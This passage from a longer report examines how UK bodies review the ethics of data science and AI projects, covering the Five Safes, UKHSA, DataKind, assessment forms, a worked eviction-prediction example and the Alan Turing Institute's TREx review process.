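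Even within the rival Five Safes scheme, Ritchie has since considered giving the project a special place. In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, Ritchie and Tava report that when the Australian government consulted the public on sharing its data, most of the concerns were about the project, such as who decides what is in the public interest and how to stop others reusing data for unapproved purposes. In their view, safe projects addresses "the big conceptual questions", while people, settings and outputs are about putting the answers into practice. They see no reason to take a project further if its planners can't show that the likely benefits outweigh the costs and reasonable risks. This is close to the argument for assessing ethics in a separate step.

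Data holders who use the Five Safes often add a separate ethics review. UK LLC, a British service that gives researchers access to data from long-term health studies, requires ethical approval for every project and has a public panel review applications, according to its *The Five Safes*. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) has its own ethics committee, and AIHW's *The Five Safes framework* lists breaching that committee's conditions as a risk under "projects". New Zealand's statistics office evaluates applications with both the Five Safes and a second framework, Ngā Tikanga Paihere, according to Data.govt.nz's *Data and tikanga*. Researchers who propose work specifically on Māori must show what value it will bring to Māori communities and how they will work with those communities, according to *Access to Linked Administrative Data Through an Indigenous Cultural Lens*. So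 in practice, data holders often use "safe projects" to record the result of a review that others have carried out.

The Five Safes also depends on someone controlling access to the data. In Ritchie and Green's table, open data come with no control over projects, because the holder has already released them to everyone. A team that downloads public satellite images to find a refugee camp does not need a data holder's approval, so any questions about the project would have to come from the team's own institution or its funder.

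### UKHSA's ethical assessment standard

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) controls access to data on infectious diseases and other threats to public health. Its *Approval standards and guidelines*, updated in August 2024, make ethical assessment one of several standards for anyone who wants the agency's protected data, meaning personal data or data from which someone might re-identify people. Like the Five Safes, the guidelines treat ethics as one part of a decision about access to data. But an applicant must meet every standard that applies, so strength on one can't make up for failure on another, as it could if the standards were averaged. UKHSA staff can approve the application, usually with conditions such as a signed data sharing agreement, or reject all or part of it.

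UKHSA requires every applicant to write an ethical assessment, whether or not the project counts as research. It must cover legal compliance, risks to the rights of the people in the data, conflicts of interest and how the results will reach those who could benefit. Applicants must also show that the benefits outweigh the risks. UKHSA's examples of ethical issues include the scientific validity of the methods and any bias that may arise, so bias isn't only a matter for data specialists.

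UKHSA also requires applicants to set out the ethical issues themselves and explain how they will deal with them. They may not simply name the committee that has approved the project or will be asked to.

For research, UKHSA requires a separate ethics review in addition to the ethics section that applicants complete in the data application. Researchers who want confidential patient information need a favourable opinion from an NHS research ethics committee. For data with the identifying details removed, they need an independent assessment by the project's sponsor, which can be a review by just one objective person using an agreed checklist. If the sponsor's review finds the work to be high risk, UKHSA can still send it to the Health Research Authority.

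Going through both reviews takes applicants more time. Their application must match the version of the study documents that the ethics reviewers approved. If the methods change, the reviewers must look again, and the application is incomplete until they approve the amendment. UKHSA then treats a resubmission as a new application. These rules may soon change, since UKHSA announced in September 2026 that it was reviewing the standards and the application form and expected to introduce new versions shortly.

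### Ethics at every stage

DataKind, the international organisation to which DataKind UK belongs, has taken a different approach. It reviews ethics at each of six stages, which Wells, a senior manager there, describes:

- Discover: staff consider the ethics of a project idea, and whether the partner is a good fit, before anyone touches the data.
- Design: they audit the data for quality, bias and missing groups, and assess the project's risks, before committing to the work.
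- Prepare: they recruit a team with varied skills and backgrounds.
- Execute: the team builds a prototype and changes it after feedback from users and the communities it would affect.
- Share: the team publishes what it has learned, including its mistakes.
- Evaluate: staff and partners check how people are using the tool, and may decide to withdraw it.

At the design stage, data assessment and ethics review are practically the same job, so the person who finds a bias can also ask whom it will hurt. The later stages deal with choices that a panel could not have foreseen at the start. Culnane and colleagues find that the Five Safes lacks such stages.

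Bruce, then DataKind's chief program officer, describes a project in which volunteers were developing an algorithm for a nonprofit that believed it had a clear right to use a dataset. Partway through, the volunteers found that the records of where the data came from were incomplete, and they couldn't confirm that people had agreed to let anyone else use their data. DataKind stopped the project when the nonprofit's answers proved inadequate.

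Bruce uses the case to argue for regular ethics checks, and it supports that argument well enough. It also shows how two assessments can both miss a problem. The nonprofit's data might have scored well on all five of Mougan and colleagues' dimensions, none of which directly covers consent, and an ethics panel that considered only the project's purpose might have found nothing wrong. But combining the two assessments didn't prevent the mistake either. DataKind also reviewed projects at the start, and Bruce says it refined its checkpoints afterwards.

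The main weakness of DataKind's approach is its lack of independence. The organisation can abandon a project, as it did here, but Wells describes no outside reviewer who could force it to. An analyst who has spent months on a model is also badly placed to recommend scrapping it. The UK Statistics Authority, for example, offers researchers ethics support from a project's design to its completion and also has an advisory committee, according to its *Data ethics*.

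### Plankton and benefit claimants

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the UK's benefits system, brought the Turing a harder case. It wanted to know how well synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, could replace the personal details it holds. According to DWP Digital's *Why synthetic data could be useful for a government department* (2021), the department had already asked three companies to turn about 5 million records of open data into 10 million synthetic ones, and had given privacy particular weight when comparing them. It then asked the Turing to test its findings more rigorously.

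For the Data Study Group, the department supplied two synthetic datasets about people claiming Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. Mougan and colleagues rate them optimal for appropriateness, reliability and sufficiency, and functional for readiness and sensitivity. The Cefas photographs of plankton also received three optimal and two functional scores.

The reliability score is especially awkward because a bias can be harmless to the analysis and still matter a great deal to claimants. The organisers knew of biases in the data but rated the data optimal for reliability because the biases had little effect on the team's measures, which tested how closely synthetic records resembled the originals. That was the right test for the challenge, but if a department's records reflect past mistakes about some group of claimants, the best synthetic copy will reproduce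 those mistakes, and so may any software built with it.

The department has also used machine learning to look for fraud and error in benefit claims. Mougan and colleagues don't connect the challenge with that work, but an ethics reviewer would want to know whether the two were connected, who would receive the synthetic records and what they could build with them. None of the five scores covers these questions, so the case for a separate judgement is strong here. The reviewer would also need to know which groups of claimants the synthetic records misrepresent, and how easily someone could trace a record back to a real person. The people who assessed the data are best able to answer these last two questions.

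## The questions an ethics review asks about a data project

For Data Study Groups, the questions come from Leslie's (2019) guide, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*. Leslie wrote it for public bodies that build AI systems, and the UK government adopted it as official guidance. Two other British lists circulate widely. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, has a scored form for researchers, and the government has a framework for anyone in the public sector who works with data or AI.

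### Leslie's guide

Leslie starts with four values that a team uses to decide whether a project is ethically permissible. "Respect" concerns people's ability to run their own lives, "connect" concerns their relationships with each other, "care" concerns their well-being, and "protect" concerns justice and the public interest. The values draw on bioethics, which mostly safeguards individuals, and on human rights, which add social and political entitlements.

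Four principles then guide how the team builds the system:

- Fairness means, at a minimum, that the system does not harm people through bias or discrimination. This applies to the data, the design of the model, its effects, and the way staff use it.
- Accountability means that a named person answers for each part of the work, and that the team keeps records which others can audit.
- Sustainability covers the system's effects on society as well as its technical safety.
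- Transparency means that the team can explain a result in everyday language and justify how it built the system.

Under fairness, Leslie asks whether the data are representative, sufficient, recent, relevant and from sound sources. Many of these questions overlap with those in a data assessment, as the question of bias did in the CityMaaS challenge.

The detailed questions are in a form called a stakeholder impact assessment. In the first section, the team answers questions about whom the project will affect and which of them are most vulnerable. It also considers whether the outcome the model predicts is a "fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable" one to aim for, and how the system might affect people's autonomy, health, privacy, equal treatment and relationships. The second section is left blank for the team's own questions about the sector and the planned use. The team completes the third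 section before launch, to check that the trained model still fits the original assessment, and the fourth after launch, to compare the expected effects with the real ones. Leslie wants the team to open the first assessment to public comment if it expects significant effects.

This schedule suits a service that a public body will run for years. A Data Study Group usually ends with a report, so its team has nothing to enter in the last section unless somebody develops the work further, as happened with the Cefas plankton model.

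Between 2021 and 2023 the Alan Turing Institute expanded the guide into eight workbooks. Its *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) keeps the four values but has six principles: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. The changes to the impact assessment are more useful. In *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), the assessment's first question is whether an AI model is the right solution, given the existing processes and the nature of the problem. A team could complete the 2019 form without considering an alternative. The new version also has more questions about rights, such as freedom of assembly and the right to a fair trial. It supplements the assessments that data protection and equality law require.

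Leslie and colleagues also discuss what to do when values conflict. In their example, an automated system makes building sites available faster, so people get homes sooner, but it also ends the long consultations that build trust between council staff and residents. A team that cares most about consequences might accept this, while a team that treats social ties as a matter of principle might refuse. The form can reveal such a conflict, but someone still has to resolve it. Leslie and colleagues recommend open discussion with the people affected and do not say which team is right.

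The Ministry of Justice's *Principles to practice* (2025) introduces another ethics framework derived from the 2019 guide. The ministry developed it with the Alan Turing Institute for its own work, after an earlier collaboration between them had shaped the guide. According to the institute's *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025), teams using the framework take a "litmus test" and fill in a stakeholder worksheet at the design stage, then answer a questionnaire during development.

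### The UK Statistics Authority's scores

The UK Statistics Authority's *Guidelines on using the ethics self-assessment process* describes a form that researchers use to score their project against six principles: public good, confidentiality and data security, methods and quality, legal compliance, public views and engagement, and transparency. For each of the 22 items under these principles, the researcher picks one of three answers, scored from 1 (lowest risk) to 3 (highest risk), and writes a justification.

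On consent, for example, a project scores 1 if people gave informed consent to all stages of the project. It scores 2 if they did not but the researchers can justify going ahead, and 3 if the researchers can't. The authority gives the analysis of large administrative datasets as an example of a justified case, since asking everyone for consent would be disproportionate.

The form averages the scores and adds weight for four sensitive features:

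- linked datasets;
- special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or religion;
- health records of individual patients;
- a focus on legally protected characteristics or on groups at greater risk of disadvantage.

The guidelines do not give the size of these weights.

An average score can hide a serious problem. A project that scored 3 for potential harm and 1 on the other 21 items would average about 1.1 before weighting. The authority therefore sets a limit for each item and highlights in red any answer that reaches it. The limit is usually 3, but it is 2 for public good because researchers should know what good a project will do before they start. An average would also hide a serious ethical problem if organisers added ethics to the five dimensions of a data assessment.

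The self-assessment has three possible outcomes. At the lowest level of risk, the project can start once the authority's data ethics team confirms the result. At the middle level, the researchers must first discuss with that team how to reduce the risks. At the highest level, if they can't reduce the risks, the project should go to the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee for a full independent review. Researchers send in every completed form, whatever its score, and the authority may audit it later.

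### The government's framework

The 2020 version of the UK government's framework had three principles (transparency, accountability and fairness) and five actions, and teams scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, dated 18 December 2025, adds four principles (privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability) and explicitly covers AI and automated decisions. Its text no longer includes the scores, and teams working on AI or data-driven technology now record their answers in a separate self-assessment tool.

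According to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), the government consulted more than 100 users on the revision and planned another update for the first half of 2026. The Government Digital Service also promised an interactive version for April 2026 in its *Guidance for AI adoption*. The published framework is still dated December 2025.

The new text is more specific about fairness than the old one. For a system that flags fraudulent claims, the UK government suggests that the most relevant test may be equal error rates between groups, while for access to grants it may be whether each group gets a proportional share. The government also tells teams not to use a system they can't make safe enough for its purpose. But it asks for independent review only "where appropriate", which gives outsiders a weaker role than they have in the Statistics Authority's process. Statisticians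 and social researchers in government should still use the authority's form.

| Who asks | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three | Who benefits, and whom could the project harm? Could the data or methods be biased? How will the team protect privacy? What do the public or the people affected think? |
| Only Leslie | Does the thing the model predicts fairly represent the project's aim? |
| Only the UK Statistics Authority | Are the methods well established, or new and untested? |
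| Only the UK government | How much electricity and water will the system use? |

### Predicting evictions

Suppose a council gives a university pseudonymised housing and school records, in which codes replace names, and asks for a model that predicts which families are at risk of eviction. The council wants to offer help before a family loses its home.

A council might build a model to find families at risk of eviction so that it can help them, but a council that owns housing also evicts people. The same list of families could go to staff who arrange repayment plans or to staff who prepare court cases, so a reviewer should first ask who will receive it. The reviewer should also ask what counts as an eviction. If the records show only court-ordered evictions from council homes, the model will have no data on private tenants or on families who leave after a warning letter.

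Replacing names with codes protects families while the university builds the model. But the council has to restore the names to help anyone, so pseudonymisation can't be the main safeguard once the council starts using the model.

#### Who benefits and who bears the errors

Say there are 10,000 families, 2% of whom will face eviction. The model finds 80% of those families but also flags 10% of the others.

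| | Face eviction | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only about one in seven flagged families is at risk. The team could truthfully report that the model classifies 90% of families correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

The 160 families benefit only if the council has help to offer and the help works. The harm to the 980 depends on what a flag leads to. A phone call about benefits advice does them little harm, but a visit from a social worker could frighten a family, and a note on its file could affect it for years. The 40 families that the model misses could be worse off than before if the council moves its advice staff from open drop-in sessions to the flagged list.

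The reviewer should also ask which families are among the 980 wrongly flagged. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 families belong to an ethnic minority, and 2% of families in both the minority and the majority face eviction. If half the false flags fall on the minority, the model wrongly flags 25% of the minority's safe families and only about 6% of the majority's. This could happen if the model relies on changes of school and minority children move more often for reasons unrelated to rent. The overall false-positive rate would still be 10%, so the team would miss the difference unless it calculated the rate for each group.

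Equal error rates don't remove every inequality, however. Suppose instead that 4% of minority families and 1.5% of majority families face eviction, which still makes 200 in total. If the model finds 80% of them in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, 25% of the flags on minority families are correct, but only 11% of those on majority families are. To make flags equally reliable for both groups, the team would have to accept unequal error rates. Leslie lists six formal definitions of fairness, warns that they conflict, and wants teams to publish a plain explanation of the one they choose. Here the choice should depend on what a flag does, because false flags matter most if it brings a court case closer, while missed families matter more if it only brings an offer of help.

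#### Consent and reuse

The families gave their details to get a home and a school place, and nobody asked them about using those details for prediction. Asking for their consent now might not solve the problem. The UK government warns that consent given to the state is rarely valid where people have little choice about using a service, and a tenant in arrears may not feel free to refuse a landlord. On the Statistics Authority's form, the project would probably score 2 for consent. It would also score 3 for public views if nobody had found out what tenants think, because the form scores "unknown" the same as "negative".

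In 2020 the UK government also asked teams whether a secondary use would make people less willing to provide the same data again. That is a real risk here, because a parent who learns that school records are used in an eviction model may stop telling the school about trouble at home that it needs to know about. A reviewer could reasonably ask the council to consult tenants and parents before it transfers any data. A separate legal assessment is needed to determine whether the transfer is lawful.

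A model that predicts evictions also predicts which applicants will make costly tenants, so private landlords would find it useful to reuse, and the council's own lettings staff might too. The data sharing agreement should therefore forbid reuse. The reviewer may have to depart from the UK Statistics Authority's form for this project, because the form gives the best score to projects that make their data available to other researchers. That scoring is sensible for most statistics, and researchers can skip the item if a data sharing agreement forbids reuse.

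#### Alternatives to a model

The council could phone every family that falls two months behind with its rent, which would require no school records. Suppose this rule would find 130 of the 200 families and wrongly flag 294 others. The model would then find 30 more families but wrongly flag 686 more, or about 23 for each extra family found. This might be worthwhile if a flag meant a friendly phone call, but it would be hard to defend if it meant a home visit.

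The UK Government's *Ethics workbook* for data analytics in children's services says teams should find out early what pressures staff face. Staff might say that they already know which families are in trouble but lack the money to help them, a problem that a model would not fix.

#### What a reviewer might require

A sensible reviewer would probably let the research go ahead, but would not yet let the council use the model. Approval could come with conditions, which the team must meet:

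- The council agrees in writing that only staff who offer help will see the flags, and that nobody will use them in eviction or lettings decisions.
- The university tests the arrears rule first, and requests school records only if housing data alone leave many families unfound.
- The team reports missed families and false flags separately for each group that the records can identify.
- The university deletes the records on an agreed date and does not release the model.
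- The council seeks a new review before it applies the model to named families.

The reviewer might also make recommendations, which the team could decline, such as publishing the results even if the simple rule wins.

### Where reasonable reviewers differ

Better information would settle many of the questions about the eviction project, but some disagreements would remain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) contains six invented research proposals for reviewers to practise on, written with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It states that none of them has a "right" answer.

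In one proposal, researchers want to study how people spread the false belief that sodium chlorite, an industrial chemical, cures diseases such as malaria and COVID-19. People have died after taking it. The team would collect public posts from Twitter, Reddit and health forums without asking the users. It would then identify the most active "misinformants" and link the same person's accounts across sites. It promises to encrypt identities and publish only aggregate results.

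One reviewer might approve this because the posts are public, the harm is severe, and asking for consent would mostly exclude the sellers, who are the people worth studying. Another might object that someone who describes an illness on a small forum under a false name doesn't expect a stranger to connect it with everything else they have written. Joining the accounts could reveal something that no single post does, which is Metcalf and Crawford's complaint about public data. Both reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much privacy people keep when they post in public.

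As a compromise, the team could link only the accounts of people who sell or organise, and study everyone else one site at a time. The first reviewer might reply that nobody can tell who the organisers are until the accounts are linked.

The proposal also has weaknesses that both reviewers should catch. In the section on consent, the applicants point out that UK copyright law lets academics scrape websites, which has no bearing on whether users agreed. They also promise not to create tools that others could use for surveillance, but software that identifies misinformants and follows them across sites looks very much like a surveillance tool.

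### Box-ticking

A team can complete any of these lists without thinking. On the UK Statistics Authority's item on bias, for example, the safest answer is that the researchers have not identified any bias "as yet", and a team that has never looked for bias can truthfully choose it. Longer forms don't necessarily help. The 2023 impact assessment by Leslie and colleagues repeats a question about discriminatory harassment word for word, which suggests that even careful people stop reading a list at some point.

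People may also ignore the lists. Computer Weekly's *Government updates data ethics framework* reports that the government revised its framework after finding "little awareness" of the earlier version across the public sector.

The objection is strongest where nobody outside the team reads the answers. The Statistics Authority asks for written justifications, which its staff can challenge. A reader who sees "no bias identified" can ask how the team looked for it. But a team can write an empty paragraph as easily as it can tick a box, so requiring written answers isn't enough by itself. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asks applicants for a written statement and also relies on a panel to read it.

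The wording of a question also matters. The eviction team could immediately answer "yes" to "Have you considered fairness?", but answering "How many safe families in each group will you flag?" would require a calculation, and the result might change the project. General lists can't contain many questions like the second one, because the useful ones depend on the case. The team can add them in Leslie's blank section, but a team that wants a quick approval has little reason to write hard questions for itself. An outside reviewer has more reason to ask them, and can use the general list to check for anything the discussion has missed, such as what happens to the school records when the project ends.

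## How the Alan Turing Institute reviews a project

Suppose the council takes its eviction project to the Alan Turing Institute. Two of the institute's researchers will build the model and keep the housing and school records in its Data Safe Haven. Before they start, they should apply for the internal ethics review described in the institute's *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy*. The institute's board approved the policy in November 2021, and its company secretary carried out an interim review of it in December 2024.

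### Which projects qualify

A project needs a TREx review if it passes a two-part test. First, it must be research, which the institute defines as "original investigation, undertaken to gain new knowledge and understanding". Developing new products or processes from existing knowledge counts, but routine testing and analysis do not. The institute judges a project by what the researchers will do, not by the contract's name, so a paid service for a client can qualify.

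Second, at least one of these must be true:

- The institute's employees, consultants or incoming secondees do some of the work, or outside researchers do it for the institute under a services agreement.
- The institute contributes something other than money, such as project managers' time or the use of the Data Safe Haven, and the contribution is more than trivial.
- The institute contributes only money, and the recipient has no adequate ethics review of its own.
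- A reasonable person would probably raise ethical concerns about the research.

The eviction project needs a review because the institute's staff will build a new model. A project can need a review without involving human subjects or personal data, so a team at the institute that used open satellite images to find a refugee camp would need one too. TREx's scope is therefore much broader than the Common Rule's.

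The clause about a reasonable person matters most for research that the institute only pays for. If it funds a fellow at a university with a sound ethics committee, it normally leaves the review to the university. But if the fellow wanted to link the online accounts of people who spread false cures, as in the Ada Lovelace Institute's practice case, a reasonable person might well object, and the project would then need a TREx review as well. However, the applicant is the first to apply this clause, and presumably sees nothing wrong with the idea.

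If another organisation had already reviewed the eviction project for the council, the institute would still carry out its own review, reasoning that other organisations have different legal duties. To save work, applicants can attach the earlier application and refer to the relevant passages. They must also report the other reviewers' decision, and the TREx panel can reopen its own decision if that approval changes.

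In *Ethics reviews*, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, tells the partners in a joint project to agree on a single review and make sure everyone is satisfied with it. The institute's approach involves more repetition and takes more of the researchers' time, but it prevents a partner's lenient committee from settling the matter alone.

### From the first form to the chief executive

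The applicant starts with Form 1, a screening form, and must also complete the institute's data protection assessment at this stage. A secretariat in the general counsel's office checks the form but will not "look beyond" the applicant's answers. If the form is in order, the secretariat asks for Form 2, the main application.

This first check is weak because an applicant who wrongly decides that a project isn't research, or that nobody would object to it, could avoid the review without anyone noticing. The institute could fairly object to investigating every form, since governance staff can't judge whether a model is original and the quick screening would become a second ethics review. It would have less reason to object to having a researcher read a few of the forms before the projects start.

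Turing Data Stories, a community project that publishes tutorials based on open data, applied to the institute's Ethics Advisory Group, apparently before TREx was introduced. Its *Turing Ethics Advisory Group practice application form* has questions about the project's purpose and methods, then about consent, privacy, and any other harm to individuals, society or the environment. Because many authors would use many datasets, the team asked the group to approve its process for reviewing stories instead of the stories themselves. Each author would assess the idea at the start, and another contributor would review the finished story before publication.

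The team gave the same three safeguards under both consent and privacy: the data must be open, they must not be personal, and linking datasets must be unlikely to make anyone easier to identify. A good reviewer would have asked how a volunteer could recognise a risky link, since New York's taxi records looked safe even to the people who released them. Instead, the applicants assessed their own safeguards in the form's final question and answered that they were sufficient.

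In TREx, the secretariat sorts each completed Form 2 into one of four categories.

| Category | What the secretariat finds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | The form does not meet the basic criteria | The secretariat explains why, and the applicant can revise and resubmit it |
| B | Few or no specific concerns are likely | A reviewer gives an opinion, then the panel does |
| C | Concerns are likely | A reviewer gives an opinion, then the panel does |
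| D | Significant concerns are likely, or the applicant cannot adequately reduce them | A reviewer and the panel consider the application, then the chief executive decides |

The eviction project would probably start in category C, because its purpose is good but the flags could reach the staff who evict people. The reviewer and the panel can both move an application to another category. The panel can also use category D to get a second opinion.

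The institute aims to have between five and twelve reviewers, drawn from its own researchers, its current or recent fellows, and people who have held equivalent positions. At least one reviewer reads the application and compares it with the institute's research ethics framework. The reviewer can give a favourable opinion, with or without conditions, or refer the application to the panel. A favourable opinion is provisional until the panel considers it at its next meeting. Reviewers can't sit on the panel, so panel members never check their own reviews.

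The panel has much the same choices as the reviewer. It can give a favourable opinion, attach conditions, or refer the project to the chief executive. Under these steps, neither can reject a project outright, although an American review board can. Only the chief executive can refuse a favourable opinion. The chief executive must consider the panel's view, but can approve the project with conditions or other safeguards even if the panel had serious doubts. Taking the case to the trustees' audit and risk committee is optional.

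There is a case for this arrangement, because a project that raises serious concerns could damage the whole institute, and the chief executive answers to the trustees for such risks. But the chief executive also answers for income and partnerships. If the eviction project came from a government department that the institute hoped to work with for years, the chief executive would have a bad reason to approve it. The institute could reduce this problem by requiring the chief executive to tell the audit committee promptly about any approval that went against the panel's advice.

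### Who sits on the panel

The panel has three to nine members, and at least three must be present, including the chair or vice-chair. The chair and vice-chair must be employees of the institute. Most other members should be employees or secondees "where practical". They need not be researchers, so someone from finance or human resources could serve.

The panel may include independent members, but these are mainly current fellows or fellows from the past five years. The institute may also recruit a lay member from outside. Both are optional, so every member could be an insider. The Common Rule, by contrast, requires at least one board member with no tie to the institution. When only three TREx members attend, two employees can outvote a lay member.

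The institute probably uses a panel of insiders more for convenience than for expertise, since employees are easier to recruit and to assemble for a meeting. It could still defend the panel on grounds of expertise, because its staff understand data science and know what its secure systems can and can't do, while many committees elsewhere lack this knowledge. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that academic and corporate research ethics committees were struggling to review the full set of ethical challenges in AI and data science. But the experts on the panel needn't be employees, since many data scientists work elsewhere.

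In-house review is also normal. ESRC expects committees to be independent, but it accepts those that universities run for their own researchers. The institute's panel is independent of the team proposing the project but not of the institute itself, and this matters most when the institute as a whole stands to gain.

The institute has stricter rules on conflicts of interest for reviewers than for panel members. A reviewer can't assess a project in which they took part or have an interest, even a perceived one, and must tell the secretariat about the conflict. A panel member with a conflict can stay if the panel takes steps to manage it and every member present agrees, though on a panel of three colleagues it might be awkward to be the only one who refuses.

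The process handles dissent better. The panel tries to agree unanimously, but otherwise decides by majority and refers a deadlock to the chief executive. After a majority decision, the written outcome must summarise the majority's opinion and, separately, the dissenters' main points. The outcome lists who attended but does not attribute comments to anyone, and the minutes are confidential. A junior employee can therefore object to a senior colleague's project without the applicant learning who objected. The applicant also learns that the approval was contested, which the word "favourable" alone would not show.

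### Why conditions bind and recommendations do not

The researchers must meet any conditions the panel sets, because its approval depends on them. For example, the panel might approve the eviction project only if the team reports false flags separately for each group of families.

The institute describes recommendations, by contrast, as constructive advice, such as telling researchers about new ethical thinking in their field. If such advice were binding, panel members would have to withhold any advice they weren't prepared to enforce, or they would end up redesigning other people's research.

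However, the institute weakens the duty to meet conditions. Researchers have to meet only "reasonable" conditions, and the passage on follow-up says they must implement them "where practical". The first qualification is hard to object to, but the second could let a team start work and then say that a condition had turned out to be impractical. A stricter rule would make the team ask the panel for permission to drop a condition.

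The conditions also bind only the applicant and the institute's other researchers on the project. The panel can't order the council to keep the flags away from its eviction staff, but it can tell the researchers not to accept any data until the council has signed an agreement to do so. This works only if the panel gives its opinion before the data arrive.

### Before the work starts

The institute says it is "preferred" that researchers get approval before they begin, but it does not prohibit them from starting earlier. It warns that a late application may receive an unfavourable opinion or leave the researchers unable to meet any conditions.

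One reason for flexibility is that a team might begin with routine analysis and only later find a question worth investigating, at which point the work becomes research. A rigid rule could also encourage researchers who had missed the deadline to keep quiet instead of applying late. Neither reason applies to the eviction project, because everybody knows from the start that the team wants the records of thousands of families. Requiring the team to try the arrears rule first is much less useful if it has already linked the school records to the housing records.

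ESRC is firmer about the research it funds. Researchers must get a review, which can be light-touch, before any data collection or analysis that involves human participants or personal data. The institute could adopt the same rule for personal data and keep its softer wording for everything else.

ESRC also sets time limits, while TREx has none. Committees should try to give a decision within a month and should take no more than 60 days, unless something beyond the research organisation's control delays them. The organisation must give its committee enough resources to meet these limits. A time limit would help anyone planning a Data Study Group, because the event has a fixed date. Under ESRC's 60-day limit, an organiser with an event on 1 September could apply by 3 July and expect a decision in time. At the institute, the organiser has to find out when the panel next meets and hope that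 it doesn't want changes.

Sending fewer projects through the full process would also save time. Every TREx application that meets the basic criteria goes to both a reviewer and the panel, even if nobody expects a problem. ESRC allows a light-touch review where the risk of substantive harm is minimal, and the University of Cambridge's *Research ethics policy* aims for scrutiny in proportion to the ethical risk.

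Cambridge has a practical version of this for datasets that its researchers use repeatedly, such as collections of photographs for training image-recognition models. The University of Cambridge's *Data Research*, guidance for its technology and physical sciences schools, suggests that research groups record seven things about each dataset:

- how the group obtained it, and who is responsible for supplying it;
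- where its creators got the personal data, for which "on the internet" is not an adequate answer;
- the terms that govern its use;
- whether the people in it consented to research, and whether that consent covers the new use;
- whether they could conceivably object, and how they could withdraw;
- which population it represents, and whom the new use might disadvantage;
- when somebody last checked all this.

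An ethics committee reviews the answers once. After that, researchers only have to report each further use, as long as neither the dataset nor how they use it has changed. The last item is on the list because people sometimes withdraw datasets. Cambridge notes that this has happened to several major ones after researchers found serious ethical problems in them, and that it greatly inconvenienced the people who relied on them.

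This shortcut is sensible because it covers a dataset only for a particular purpose. A committee that had approved a set of street photographs for research on detecting cars would have to review them again if someone wanted to use them to recognise faces. The shortcut wouldn't help the eviction project with its first review. If the institute's team repeated the analysis each year with updated records, the committee would have to decide whether new families make it a different dataset. Cambridge's guidance doesn't answer that question, and a cautious committee would at least ask whether the council had changed how it uses the flags.

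### Checks after approval

Each panel outcome includes a date for follow-up. The Alan Turing Institute says that the secretariat "may" then ask whether the researchers have met their conditions, and the panel can change its opinion if they haven't. Following up would be worthwhile for the eviction project, because the team can't calculate the separate error rates until it has trained the model.

The panel may also examine a sample of exempt research, meaning research that meets none of the four criteria in the second part of the test. If it finds that a project should have been reviewed, it can ask for a retrospective review. This partly makes up for the weak check of Form 1. But the sample excludes work that the applicant didn't classify as research, so someone who described the eviction model as routine analysis would avoid both the review and the sampling.

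Outside auditors may occasionally check some of the panel's decisions. The only regular check the institute commits to is an annual report on TREx to the audit and risk committee. The report may cover recurring problems and category D cases. The committee also approves an annual statement on research integrity, which the institute publishes.

According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the committee also oversees audit, finance, risk, data protection, cyber security, whistleblowing, safeguarding, and health and safety, and it had two members. The members could probably spot a rise in category D cases, but they are unlikely to have time to examine whether the panel is too lenient.

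### The 2026 policy review and the reorganisation

The audit committee was due to review the TREx policy in November 2026. In early December there was no public sign that it had, and the latest available version was still the one from December 2024.

The institute is running its ethics review during a long reorganisation. In the year to March 2025, it examined more than 100 research projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. It then began restructuring its operational teams. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports that the institute warned about 50 of its more than 400 staff that they might lose their jobs. TREx needs at least five reviewers, three panel members and a secretariat, nearly all from inside the institute, so departures could slow it down or leave it short of expertise. In its annual report, which its chair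 signed in December 2025, the institute describes its ethics review as "adequately resourced" and says it plans to review its policies to fit the new structure.

Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* names George Williamson as the institute's chief executive from May 2026, so he now decides category D cases. The chair of the trustees, Doug Gurr, also left that spring.

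The institute's funder, UKRI, also wants different research from it. In April 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, stronger governance, and the return of external scientific advice. UKRI asked for a plan by September, to be assessed independently. According to a midterm review described in Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money by the end of November.

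More defence work would probably mean more projects that worry a reasonable person, and so more decisions for the chief executive. TREx covers the institute's subsidiaries, including the one that receives the income from its defence and security partnership. That subsidiary brought in £14.4 million of the group's £49 million income in 2024–25. But TREx doesn't cover the work employees do on secondment to other organisations, such as ministries, where the host's rules apply instead. This exception will matter more if secondments to defence bodies become more common. The external advisers UKRI wants would advise on science, but the institute could use the same search to fill the panel's optional lay seat.

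## Making research funding conditional on review

The Alan Turing Institute can send a project to its ethics panel because it employs the researchers or lends them its facilities. A funder can instead withhold money until researchers complete a review, even if no law requires one. Bernstein and colleagues call funding a rare moment of leverage in a university. Researchers whose AI projects never reach a review board still need money. Conferences can also require an ethics statement, but only after a team has finished the work.

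The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 as a requirement for grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI ran one competition for a few large grants and another for many small seed grants. Researchers who disliked the requirement could look for money elsewhere, so Bernstein and colleagues think the ESR does not threaten academic freedom. They accept that the question would need more thought if many funders adopted the same requirement. Because other funding is available, the ESR can keep HAI from funding a project but can't stop the project itself.

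### From the statement to the money

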